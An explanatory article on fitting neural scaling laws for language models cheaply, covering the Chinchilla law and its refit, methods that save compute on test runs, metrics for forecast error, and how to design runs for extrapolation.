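# Estimating neural scaling laws from cheap and truncated training runs

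## What a scaling law is and what it costs to fit one

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size and the amount of training it gets. Developers of large language models fit these laws to results from small models to predict how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Each result requires a training run, and the compute for these runs can itself become a large expense. A growing body of work therefore looks for ways to fit a law from fewer, shorter or better chosen runs.

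A scaling law predicts a language model's loss. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over unseen text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the right token, and a loss of 2.13 to about 12%. Some studies report the loss in bits per character or per byte instead, which changes only the scale.

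For a fixed architecture and training recipe, the loss depends mainly on two numbers. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Together they determine the compute C, the count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared 6ND with an itemised count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

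A learning curve plots the loss of one training run against the compute spent so far. The loss of a small model drops quickly and then flattens. A large model needs more compute for each step, so its loss drops more slowly at first, but it ends lower. When the curves for many model sizes are plotted together, their lower edge is the loss-compute frontier, the lowest loss that any of the models reaches at each level of compute.

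### Two forms of the law

The simpler form goes straight through that frontier. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, write it as

L(C) = (C/a)^(-g)

with two constants, a and g, to estimate. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −g. It has no floor, so with enough compute the predicted loss goes to zero. Real text does not allow that, because nobody can be certain of every next word. The form works only over a limited range of compute, and Schram and colleagues fix that range before they fit.

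The other form, from Hoffmann and colleagues, keeps size and tokens apart:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. Those two terms make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed part of the same data and fitted it again. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes their result as

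L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the refitted law adds a size penalty of 0.357 and a token penalty of 0.356 to a floor of 1.82, giving a loss of 2.53. Making the model and its training tokens ten times larger multiplies the compute by 100 and lowers the penalties to 0.160 and 0.153, for a loss of 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 1.96. A power law without a floor, fitted to the first two points, would predict 1.79 for the third, which is below the floor. A frontier law therefore needs a stated range. The scaling law in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent open-weight model, avoids this problem by adding a constant to the power law in C.

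### How Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs

Current practice largely goes back to "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", a DeepMind study of how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more tokens. The study estimated the best split in three ways.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fixed a set of model sizes, from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters, and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. It smoothed the learning curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law fitted to these lowest-loss points showed that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.50. All of the points came from the last 15% of a run.

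In their next procedure, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute instead. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and, at each one, trained models of different sizes, setting the number of training tokens so that every run used the same compute. The final losses at one budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, which researchers call an IsoFLOP profile. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes. By this method, the best size grows as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

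Their last procedure pooled the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted L(N,D) to all of them at once, with an error function that limits the pull of outliers and a grid of starting values to avoid poor local solutions. The best split then follows from algebra. Put D = C/(6N) into the law, set the derivative with respect to N to zero, and the result is

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) · (C/6)^β

so the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of 0.46, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues dispute the intervals, and it is easy to see why: the refitted values above give 0.51, far outside. Two fits to largely the same runs can disagree by much more than their stated uncertainty.

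The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that ten times the compute should be used to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. The largest IsoFLOP budget in their experiments was about 1/190 of Gopher's compute.

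### What the exhaustive method has cost

The simplest way to collect data for these fits is to train every candidate size for every candidate length, running each to its planned end. Schram and colleagues call this the exhaustive approach. It yields the most trustworthy law, and researchers judge approaches that use less compute against it. It also takes many runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each.

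Fitting a law with more variables takes far more compute. In *Predictable Scale*, Part I, known as Step Law, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many tokens go into one step). They swept a grid of both settings for each combination of model size and training length. The study took 3,700 models, about 100 trillion tokens and nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs, which they estimate cost over $1 million. One combination, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, took 120 runs. By 6ND, those runs total 7.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, about six times the compute needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model at Hoffmann and colleagues' best split between parameters and tokens.

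Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used even more compute for Part II. They trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million GPU hours on the similar H100, to map how loss varies with model size and training tokens for a law they named Farseer. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the 404 runs available from that work are the largest public dataset for a single training recipe. The models in those runs have about 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, which is small compared with current frontier models.

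Even with a reduced set of experiments, fitting scaling laws can take nearly as much compute as training the final model. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the scaling laws for MIST, a family of chemistry models, took 4,760 GPU-hours, while the final model with 1.8 billion parameters took 5,344. The paper estimates that a full grid of 32 sizes and 19 token counts would have taken ten times as much compute as the reduced set, and a grid over every setting considered about 3,500 times as much.

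### Where the compute goes

The costs are very unevenly spread over the runs, and a ladder shows this best. A ladder is a series of models of increasing size, all with the same number of tokens per parameter. If each model is twice the size of the last, it also trains on twice the tokens, so 6ND rises fourfold at every rung. With 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Share of the total |
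|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 4.7% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 75.1% |

If each run uses a quarter of the compute of the next larger one, the largest run takes at least three quarters of the total, however many smaller runs there are, because a quarter plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth and so on adds up to less than a third of the largest run. Adding one more run at the top therefore takes at least three times as much compute as all the runs below it combined.

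The smallest models in a scaling ladder take little compute to train, but they may not be very informative. Reflection AI's ladder for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters (those that work on any one token), ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The team found little signal in models below 0.5 billion. At fixed tokens per parameter, training the 6-billion model takes about a fifteenth of the compute needed for Beam, but the compute adds up because every proposed change to the pretraining recipe had to go through the ladder. The finished model's loss matched the forecast.

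A ladder is enough to fit L(C), which has two constants, but it is a poor basis for fitting L(N,D). When D is always the same multiple of N, the size penalty and the token penalty shrink together, and because α and β are so close in the refit, the two penalties are hard to separate. Separating them requires a grid of runs in which N and D vary independently.

In a grid of training runs, most of the compute goes to the runs with the largest model size or the longest training length. If a grid has six sizes and six lengths, each double the last, these make up 11 of the 36 runs and take 76% of the compute.

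### Where the savings are

Most methods for saving compute try to reduce the compute spent on those large runs, and one way is to use a run more than once. A run of 160 billion tokens passes through 80 billion, and a checkpoint, the saved state of the model at that point, gives a loss for the shorter length. In the six-by-six grid, taking all the shorter lengths from the longest runs would halve the compute. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), an academic study with over 450 runs, estimates its compute at about 3,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the shorter pretraining runs because checkpoints from longer runs can replace them. The replacement is inexact because of the learning-rate schedule. A run planned for 80 billion tokens would have lowered its learning rate sooner and ended with a lower loss than the checkpoint.

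Developers can also stop a run early and predict the rest. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes work by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, who suggest training the target model on about 30% of its tokens and extrapolating. Doing this for the top rung in the table would cut the cost of the whole ladder to a little under half.

Many runs are unnecessary for fitting a frontier law, because only the lowest learning curve at each level of compute counts. Schram and colleagues start all the candidate models on a small budget, drop the ones that look weak and give the freed compute to the rest. Large models may look weak early on and be dropped too soon, so the researchers also use a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how each learning curve will continue.

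Choosing which runs to train can also save compute. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the compute each candidate run would need, in most cases as 6ND, and pick runs one at a time by how much each should improve the forecast for the large models of interest. They often came close to the accuracy of a fit on every candidate while using about 10% of the compute needed to run them all.

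Finally, a developer may be able to reuse information from existing runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas suggest that a developer with very little compute train a single small model and take the law's remaining constants from a model family with a similar architecture, though they warn that this may fail for encoder–decoder models, which process input and output in separate parts. The Step Law fit for the best batch size uses only the best result from each sweep. Schaipp also uses the results for the other batch sizes, and recovered nearly the same rule from 28% of the runs.

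## Measuring the error of a cheap fit

Measuring the error of a cheap fit requires a reference to compare it with and a formula for the difference between them. Studies differ on both, and the same fit can look accurate under one formula and useless under another.

### What to compare a fit with

The most direct way to measure the error is to compare the law's predictions with the measured losses of models larger than any in the fit. Researchers seldom train new large models for this. Instead, they hide the most expensive runs in a finished set, fit the law to the rest and predict the hidden losses. In Li and colleagues' test of the Farseer law, the hidden set, which they call the target region, has only 7 runs. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to AI agents that look for scaling laws. Every hidden run is larger in scale than any run the agent can pay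 for, and in the median task the typical hidden run costs 7.4 times as much as the typical available one.

Held-out losses are measured, but each usually comes from a single run and so includes that run's random variation. The held-out runs are also limited to sizes somebody could already afford. The model a developer is planning is often much larger, so the test covers only part of the extrapolation.

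The alternative is to compare the law fitted with less compute to one fitted with more. Schram and colleagues trained 90 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, and fitted a frontier law, the full-data law, to all 90 learning curves. In each trial of their method, they drew 5, 10 or 20 of the 90 models at random, split a limited training budget between them and fitted a law to the results. They compared this law with the full-data law and with the chosen-models law, which is fitted to the same 5, 10 or 20 models after all of them train to the end. The gap from the chosen-models law comes only from stopping runs early, while the gap from the full-data law also includes the effect of leaving out the other models.

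Li and colleagues test the full-data law on the target region alongside the cheap fits. They treat its score as a reference, not as the truth, so a cheap fit can in principle score better.

### Why there is no gold standard

Schram and colleagues warn that no single correct law exists, because a fitted law depends on the compute range and the set of models. The range matters because a straight-line frontier law leaves out the irreducible loss. On logarithmic axes, the downward slope of the frontier from the refitted law in *Chinchilla Scaling* falls from 0.085 at 10^18 FLOPs to 0.051 at 10^20 and 0.019 at 10^23. A straight line fitted between 10^18 and 10^20 will therefore be too steep for larger runs, however many runs are used to fit it.

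The choice of models affects the fitted law even when the range of compute stays the same. Schram and colleagues fitted one law to smaller models and another to larger ones over the same range, and the two laws differed. None of their models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, so their frontier is the best that a developer with a limited amount of text can do, whereas the law from Hoffmann and colleagues assumes that more text is always available.

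Fixing the runs and the formula does not determine a single scaling law. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used Hoffmann and colleagues' pooled method to fit L(N,D) to four published sets of runs, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts for up to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 on one set and up to 146 on another.

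Poor optimization explains only some of that spread. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, but on synthetic data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible error that still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. Their algorithm divides the space of possible coefficients into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes give a range guaranteed to contain the forecasts of all near-optimal fits. That range is a fairer standard than a single full-data law. If a cheap fit's forecast falls inside it, the full set of runs gives no reason to prefer a different forecast.

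The reference law can also be wrong because of a faulty fit. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, Hoffmann and colleagues' optimizer stopped too early because they averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original coefficients implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and the results of their other two methods. A correct cheap fit would therefore have looked wrong when compared with the original law.

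### Absolute relative error

The most common measure for a single forecast is the absolute relative error (ARE):

ARE = |L − L̂| / L

Here L is the measured loss and L̂ is the loss the law predicts. With several target models, researchers report the average ARE. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the study behind the MIT News article, used this measure on more than 1,000 laws. For each family of models, they fitted the law to all but the largest size, then averaged the ARE over the largest size's checkpoints from 30% of the training tokens onward. Averaging over most of a run is less sensitive to noise than using a single final loss, but it is a weaker test of how well the law predicts the final loss, which developers usually want to know.

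ARE is easy to read, but it drops the sign of the error. A law that is always 4% too high gets the same ARE as one that is 4% too high for half the models and 4% too low for the others. Choshen and colleagues note that ARE can therefore overstate the error when comparing two candidate recipes. If the laws for both recipes are off in the same direction, much of the error cancels in the comparison.

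An ARE also needs a baseline, because losses do not vary much. Choshen and colleagues tried the simplest forecast, that the large model would only match the best small model in the fit. This forecast was off by 18% on average, usually by more than 10%, and almost never by less than 5%. So across the families they studied, a law with an ARE of 4% was far better than no law.

The baseline is much harder to beat when the small models are close to the target. By the refitted law, the best model at 10^22 FLOPs has a loss of 2.14 and the best at 10^23 has 2.03. A baseline that assumes no improvement over a run with a tenth of the compute is therefore wrong by only 5.4%, and a law with 4% error hardly improves on that.

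### R² on the target region

Li and colleagues and Meng and colleagues score their fits with R², which compares the errors of the law with the spread of the target losses:

R² = 1 − Σ(L − L̂)² / Σ(L − L̄)²

The sums run over the models in the target region, and L̄ is their average loss. A perfect forecast scores 1. A law that does no better than predicting the average for every model scores 0, and a worse law scores below 0, with no lower limit. Li and colleagues clip their scores to between −1 and 1 so that a few very bad fits do not dominate an average, but this gives every fit that scored below −1 the same value. Meng and colleagues leave the scores unclipped and report medians and the share of runs above fixed thresholds.

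R² depends heavily on how much the target losses differ from each other. Suppose they average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the law predicts every one of them 4% too high. The ARE is 4%. The mean squared error is

0.04² × (2.0² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.0064

and the variance of the losses is 0.06² = 0.0036, so

R² = 1 − 0.0064/0.0036 ≈ −0.78

By R², the law predicts the target losses much worse than guessing their mean would. If those losses had a standard deviation of 0.3, the same 4% error would give an R² of 0.93.

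The law in this example still ranks every target model correctly, so a developer could use it to choose the best configuration. A developer could not do this with a law that predicts a loss of 2.0 for every model. Yet if the losses are normally distributed, that law has an ARE of about 2.4% and an R² of 0, both better than the first law's.

Comparing a law with the average is also a strict test, because nobody knows the average loss of the target models before training them. A developer can always forecast no improvement, and a law with an R² near zero on a narrow target region may still beat that forecast and be useful before training.

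Random variation between runs also limits R². If the losses in the example vary with a standard deviation of 0.008 when a run is repeated, even a law that predicted the expected loss of every model exactly would have an R² of about 0.98. In a target region where the losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, its R² would be about 0.84.

### Area between curves

ARE and R² need measured losses. The area between curves (AbC) instead compares two laws over a range of compute that the researcher picks:

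AbC = ∫ |f̂(x) − f(x)| dx

The natural reading is that x is the logarithm of the compute, f is the loss (or its logarithm) under the reference law, and f̂ is the same quantity under the cheap law. Schram and colleagues define the measure with a plot and a compute range instead of a formula and give no units for the area, although they ran their experiments with compute and loss on logarithmic scales.

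The difference in loss that an area represents depends heavily on the base of the logarithms. Schram and colleagues used a range of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. If both axes are in base-10 logarithms, that range is 2 units wide, so an area of 0.1 between two laws is an average gap of 0.05, or about 12% in loss. With natural logarithms, the range is 4.6 units wide and the same area is a difference of about 2%. The areas they report, between 0.05 and 0.19, are useful for ranking the methods in their own study but hard to convert into an error in loss or compare with another study.

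AbC's second limitation is that it covers only the chosen range. Two frontier laws that cross at 10^19 FLOPs and have slopes that differ by 0.02 will differ by 4.7% at either end of the range from 10^18 to 10^20, and by about half that on average. At 10^23 they differ by 20%. In the nanoGPT study, the largest run took about 9 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the range ended roughly where the measurements did. A small AbC there is evidence that the low-compute method reproduced the high-compute law within the range of the data, but not that either law would accurately forecast a much larger model.

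### Loss regret

Schram and colleagues also report the loss regret, which is about the models and not the law:

regret = (lowest loss reached within the budget) − (lowest loss if every chosen model trained to the end)

A regret of zero means that the method found and fully trained the best model. The average regrets were between 0.32 and 0.67, while the nanoGPT losses start near 10.9 before training and reach 2.6 for the best model. Some regret is unavoidable when the budget is a few percent of what full training takes, so regret depends on the size of the budget as well as the quality of the choices.

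Regret can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the law. The AbC from the chosen-models law was 0.12 in the setting with the lowest average regret (0.32) and 0.06 in the setting with the highest (0.67). A frontier law uses the lowest losses over a range of compute, and a method can trace that range well without bringing any model close to its best. Regret matters to a developer who also wants to keep the best model from the experiment.

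### Is 4% the practical limit?

Choshen and colleagues argue that an ARE of about 4% is the best a developer should expect, or needs. Retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%, or up to 4% in the paper's summary, so a law cannot be expected to predict a single run more closely than that. They also surveyed published comparisons of training choices and found no widely adopted change supported by a difference of less than 4%. For example, removing duplicate documents from the training text lowered the loss of Pythia, a family of open models, by about 5%. Most differences were larger, and they conclude that even a law with an ARE of 20% can distinguish between many modelling choices.

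The evidence on random variation is weaker than the 4% figure suggests. For the 3.5%, Choshen and colleagues cite a 2021 study that retrained BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Other repeated runs have varied far less:

- *Pre-training on little text.* *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes five repeats of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the order of the text changed. Changing only the weights gave 0.0076 and changing only the order gave 0.0072.
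- *Translation.* In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), researchers trained eight model sizes with four seeds each. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The average standard deviation of the final test loss was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the test set.
- *Whole learning curves.* van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that training followed a highly consistent course across seeds.

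A standard deviation of 0.008 on a loss of 2 is 0.4%, about a tenth of the proposed limit, though these models are small. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is typically about three standard deviations, or 1.2% here. Occasional runs are also bad. Choshen and colleagues found that including one Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, made forecasts for larger models worse. So 4% is better understood as a bad case than as the normal variation between runs.

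At least one forecast has been much more accurate. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of Marin's series of open models, the Marin team used models trained with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run. They published the forecast in advance, and it came within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is a single forecast, and Marin scaled every model with one carefully designed recipe, whereas Choshen and colleagues used whatever model families other developers had released. But it shows that the randomness of training does not prevent errors below 4%.

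The survey of adopted changes has a different problem, because many of the experiments behind it used small models, and a 4% difference in loss means much less for a small model than for a large one.

### What a 4% difference is worth

We can use the refitted law to convert a difference in loss into compute. At 10^23 FLOPs, the law predicts the lowest loss for a model with about 29 billion parameters trained on 570 billion tokens. The size penalty is 0.110 and the token penalty is 0.105, so the reducible loss is 0.215. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.817 gives a total of 2.032.

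A 4% fall is 0.081, and all of it must come out of the reducible part. That has to shrink from 0.215 to 0.134, which is 62% of its old value. When N and D both grow at their best rates, the two penalties shrink at the same speed, and the reducible loss is proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

The compute must therefore grow by a factor of

0.62^(−1/0.178) ≈ 14

With the original coefficients from Hoffmann and colleagues, which give a lower floor, the factor is about 8. Under either version, a 4% error in the forecast makes the compute needed to reach the target loss uncertain by nearly a factor of 10. The table gives the factor under the refitted law for smaller differences and for a run at 10^20 FLOPs.

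| Fall in loss | Extra compute at 10^20 FLOPs | Extra compute at 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.04 times | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2% | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 4% | 2.3 times | 14 times |

At the smaller scale, a 4% improvement in loss is equivalent to slightly more than doubling the compute. This agrees with an example in the survey by Choshen and colleagues, where doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered its loss by roughly 4%. Near 10^23 FLOPs, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 1.2%, so a standard that made sense for small models would miss almost every improvement that matters for a large one.

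### Matching the accuracy to the decision

How accurate a scaling law needs to be depends on its use. To decide whether a large run is worth paying for, a developer needs to know the level of the loss, so the right test is ARE on held-out larger models. The acceptable error depends on the compute at stake. If the choice is between a run of 10^23 FLOPs and one twice as large, the error in the predicted difference between their losses has to be much smaller than 1.2%. The error in each predicted loss can be larger, as long as both predictions are off by about the same amount.

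Choosing between two recipes also depends on a difference in loss, so a bias shared by both does little harm and random variation is the main concern. If each run varies by 0.008, the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.011. At a loss of 2.03 that is 0.6%, which under the refitted law matches the gain from about 35% more compute. To detect smaller gains, a developer needs repeated runs or several model sizes, and a better formula will not help.

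The loss is less sensitive to how a fixed compute budget is split between parameters and tokens. At 10^23 FLOPs, training a model twice the best size on half the tokens raises the loss by only 0.3%. A law that led to this mistake would score as excellent on every measure in this section. But a correctly split run could have reached the same loss with 16% less compute, so the error to report for this decision is the wasted compute.

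Meng and colleagues keep the error of a fit and the FLOPs used by its experiments as separate numbers for a similar reason. They argue that any fixed exchange rate between the two would build in one developer's preferences. A 1% error is acceptable to someone planning a run of 10^20 FLOPs, but may be too much for someone planning a run a thousand times larger.

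## How cost and forecast error trade off

Spending less compute on a fit usually makes the forecast worse, by an amount that depends on which runs the developer gives up. In a simple case that can be worked out exactly, a developer wants to forecast the loss of a run at 10^22 FLOPs. Under the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the best use of that compute is a model with about 9 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens. The developer's test runs can use up to 10^20 FLOPs each, which at the best split between parameters and tokens means a model with about 850 million parameters.

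### A straight line with a known floor

Assume for now that the developer knows the irreducible loss E. If every run uses the best split between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss is a power of the compute, and its logarithm follows a straight line:

log10(L − E) = a + bx, where x = log10 C

The slope b is about −0.18 under the refitted law. Each measured value misses the line by a random amount with standard deviation s, which is the same for every run. The usual way to fit the line is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared misses. The fitted line always passes through the average of the runs, so the forecast is

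forecast = y_mean + b̂ · (x_target − x_mean)

where y_mean is the average of the measured values and b̂ is the fitted slope. Both contain errors. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n. The slope has a variance of s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (x − x_mean)², and its error grows with the distance to the target. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

standard error = s · √(1/n + (x_target − x_mean)²/Sxx)

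The term 1/n is the uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the runs, and it shrinks with every extra run. The other term is the uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the runs to the target and shrinks when the runs cover a wider range of compute. Cost limits how much compute a developer can use for a run.

This is the error in the expected loss at the target. *Notes on linear regression analysis* (Nau, 2014) explains that a forecast for a single run must also allow for that run's own random variation, which adds 1 under the square root.

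Repeated runs give a rough value for s. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model in which only the initial weights or the order of the text changed. On average, the losses of two such runs differed by roughly 0.011 to 0.016, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.014, slightly more than the 0.008 from the repeated 300-million-parameter runs. At 10^19 FLOPs the refitted law gives a reducible loss of 1.11, so a standard deviation of 0.01 is 0.9% of it, or s ≈ 0.004 in base-10 logarithms.

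### Three sets of runs

The table compares three ways to choose the runs for a forecast at 10^22 FLOPs.

| Design | Runs | Compute (FLOPs) | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One each at 10^18, 10^18.5, 10^19, 10^19.5 and 10^20 | 1.46 × 10^20 | 1.95s |
| B | Design A without the run at 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^19 (31% of A) | 2.95s |
| C | Ten at 10^18 and four at 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^19 (34% of A) | 2.21s |

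In design A, the mean of x is 19, Sxx is 2.5 and the target is 3 units from the mean. The standard error is therefore s·√(0.2 + 3.6), and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the slope. Design B leaves out the largest run, which saves 69% of the compute but raises the standard error by half, because it halves Sxx and moves the mean of x further from the target. Design C takes about the same compute as B, but its standard error is only 13% higher than A's.

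The difference comes from how much each run contributes to the forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write the forecast as a weighted sum of the measurements, in which each run has the weight

1/n + (x_target − x_mean)(x − x_mean)/Sxx

In design A, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the reducible loss of the largest run comes out 1% too high, the forecast will be about 1.4% too high. The same mistake in the smallest run makes the line steeper and the forecast 1% too low. Dropping the middle run saves 7% of the compute and raises the error only from 1.95s to 1.96s, whereas dropping the smallest run saves less than 1% and raises the error to 2.51s.

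In design C, the forecast is four times the average at 10^19 minus three times the average at 10^18. These large multipliers amplify the noise in the averages, but averaging several runs at each point reduces that noise. The resulting standard error is s·√(16/4 + 9/10), or 2.21s.

*Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2014) reviews the theory of where to place measurements for extrapolation, which goes back to Hoel and Levine. For a straight line, if every measurement takes the same compute, the best design splits the measurements between the two ends of the available range in proportion to the size of each end's weight. If compute differs, the number of runs at each end should be proportional to the weight divided by the square root of the compute per run. With weights of 3 at the small end and 4 at the large end, and a tenfold difference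 in compute, this gives 2.4 small runs for every larger one. Design C is close to this ratio, with ten small runs and four larger ones, and the larger runs take 80% of its compute.

If random variation were the only source of error, even smaller runs would be better. With the same compute as design A, a developer could train 26 models at 10^18 FLOPs and 12 at 10^19, for an error of 1.30s. Making the runs ten times smaller again, with 300 at 10^17 and 116 at 10^18, would cut the error to 0.52s. At 10^17 FLOPs, the best model has only about 25 million parameters. The calculation must leave out some other source of error, because it implies that nobody should train a large model to fit a scaling law.

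### When the line is not quite straight

What is missing is the possibility that the formula is wrong. Suppose the true law has a slight curve:

log10(L − E) = a + bx + k(x − 19)²

If k is positive, the loss falls more slowly at high compute than a straight line predicts. At the target, x − 19 is 3, so the true value is 9k above the linear part. In design A, the curvature raises the fitted line by 0.5k and leaves its slope unchanged, so the forecast is 8.5k too low. The forecast is 10.25k too low in design B and 12k too low in design C.

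This error is a bias, so repeating runs does not reduce it. For any fit to runs at only two levels of compute, the bias equals k times the product of the two levels' distances from the target, which is 12k in design C (4 × 3). Moving the runs down to 10^17 and 10^18 increases it to 20k (5 × 4), although that plan had by far the smallest error from random variation. Using many small runs reduces the noise but makes the forecast most sensitive to a wrong formula.

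Counting both errors, design C beats design B when k is less than about 0.31s. Above that, a developer with this much compute does better with the four spread-out runs, and it is most important to include the run at 10^20.

Five runs are too few to reveal the curve unless it is strong. Estimated from design A, k has a standard error of 1.07s, so a curve with k = s would be indistinguishable from noise, yet it would put the forecast off by 8.5s, more than four times the error from random variation. Adding the curve to the fitted formula removes this bias but raises the forecast's standard error from 1.95s to 9.3s. With design B, the standard error would rise to 20.7s.

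Design C cannot detect curvature, because a straight line passes exactly through the averages of any two groups. *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests* (2006) describes this as a general weakness of designs that are optimal for one assumed polynomial, and proposes choosing only among designs that also allow a good test of whether that polynomial fits.

Confidence intervals do not account for bias either, only for random variation. An interval's width depends on the standard error and on the number of runs used to estimate s. The half-width of a 95% interval is 3.2 standard errors for the five runs of design A, 4.3 for the four runs of design B and 2.2 for the fourteen runs of design C. The intervals are therefore about ±6.2s, ±12.7s and ±4.8s, so design C has the narrowest interval even though it has the largest bias.

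### Where the curve comes from

A curve in this example most likely comes from an error in the floor, E. The calculation assumed that the developer knows E, but in practice the developer has to estimate it in the same fit as the other constants. If the estimate is too low, part of the floor counts as reducible loss, and the logarithm of the reducible loss no longer follows a straight line.

Suppose the refitted law is exactly right, with a floor of 1.817, but the developer uses a floor of 1.767. The next table gives the resulting forecast error at 10^22 FLOPs, as a percentage of the true loss of 2.141, next to the standard error for s = 0.004.

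| Design | Error from random variation | Error from a floor that is 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| B | 0.41% | 0.85% |
| C | 0.31% | 0.94% |

For all three designs, using the wrong floor adds more forecast error than the noise does. Design C is better than design B only if the floor is accurate to within about 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 and the refitted floor of 1.82 differ by 0.13, although both come from largely the same runs.

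Lourie and colleagues measured how uncertain the floor is when all the models are small. They fitted L(N,D) several times, each to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed well near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of the floor varied greatly from sample to sample. Far enough from the data, the difference between two extrapolated laws is essentially the difference between two unreliable estimates of the floor.

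This affected a comparison in the same study between two ways of placing normalization layers, the parts of a language model that rescale its internal signals. The pre-norm design puts them before each processing step, and the post-norm design puts them after it. Pre-norm was better over the whole range of sizes trained. When each design had its own floor, the extrapolated laws put post-norm ahead at some larger scale, but when both shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues relied mainly on the comparison at scales near those they trained.

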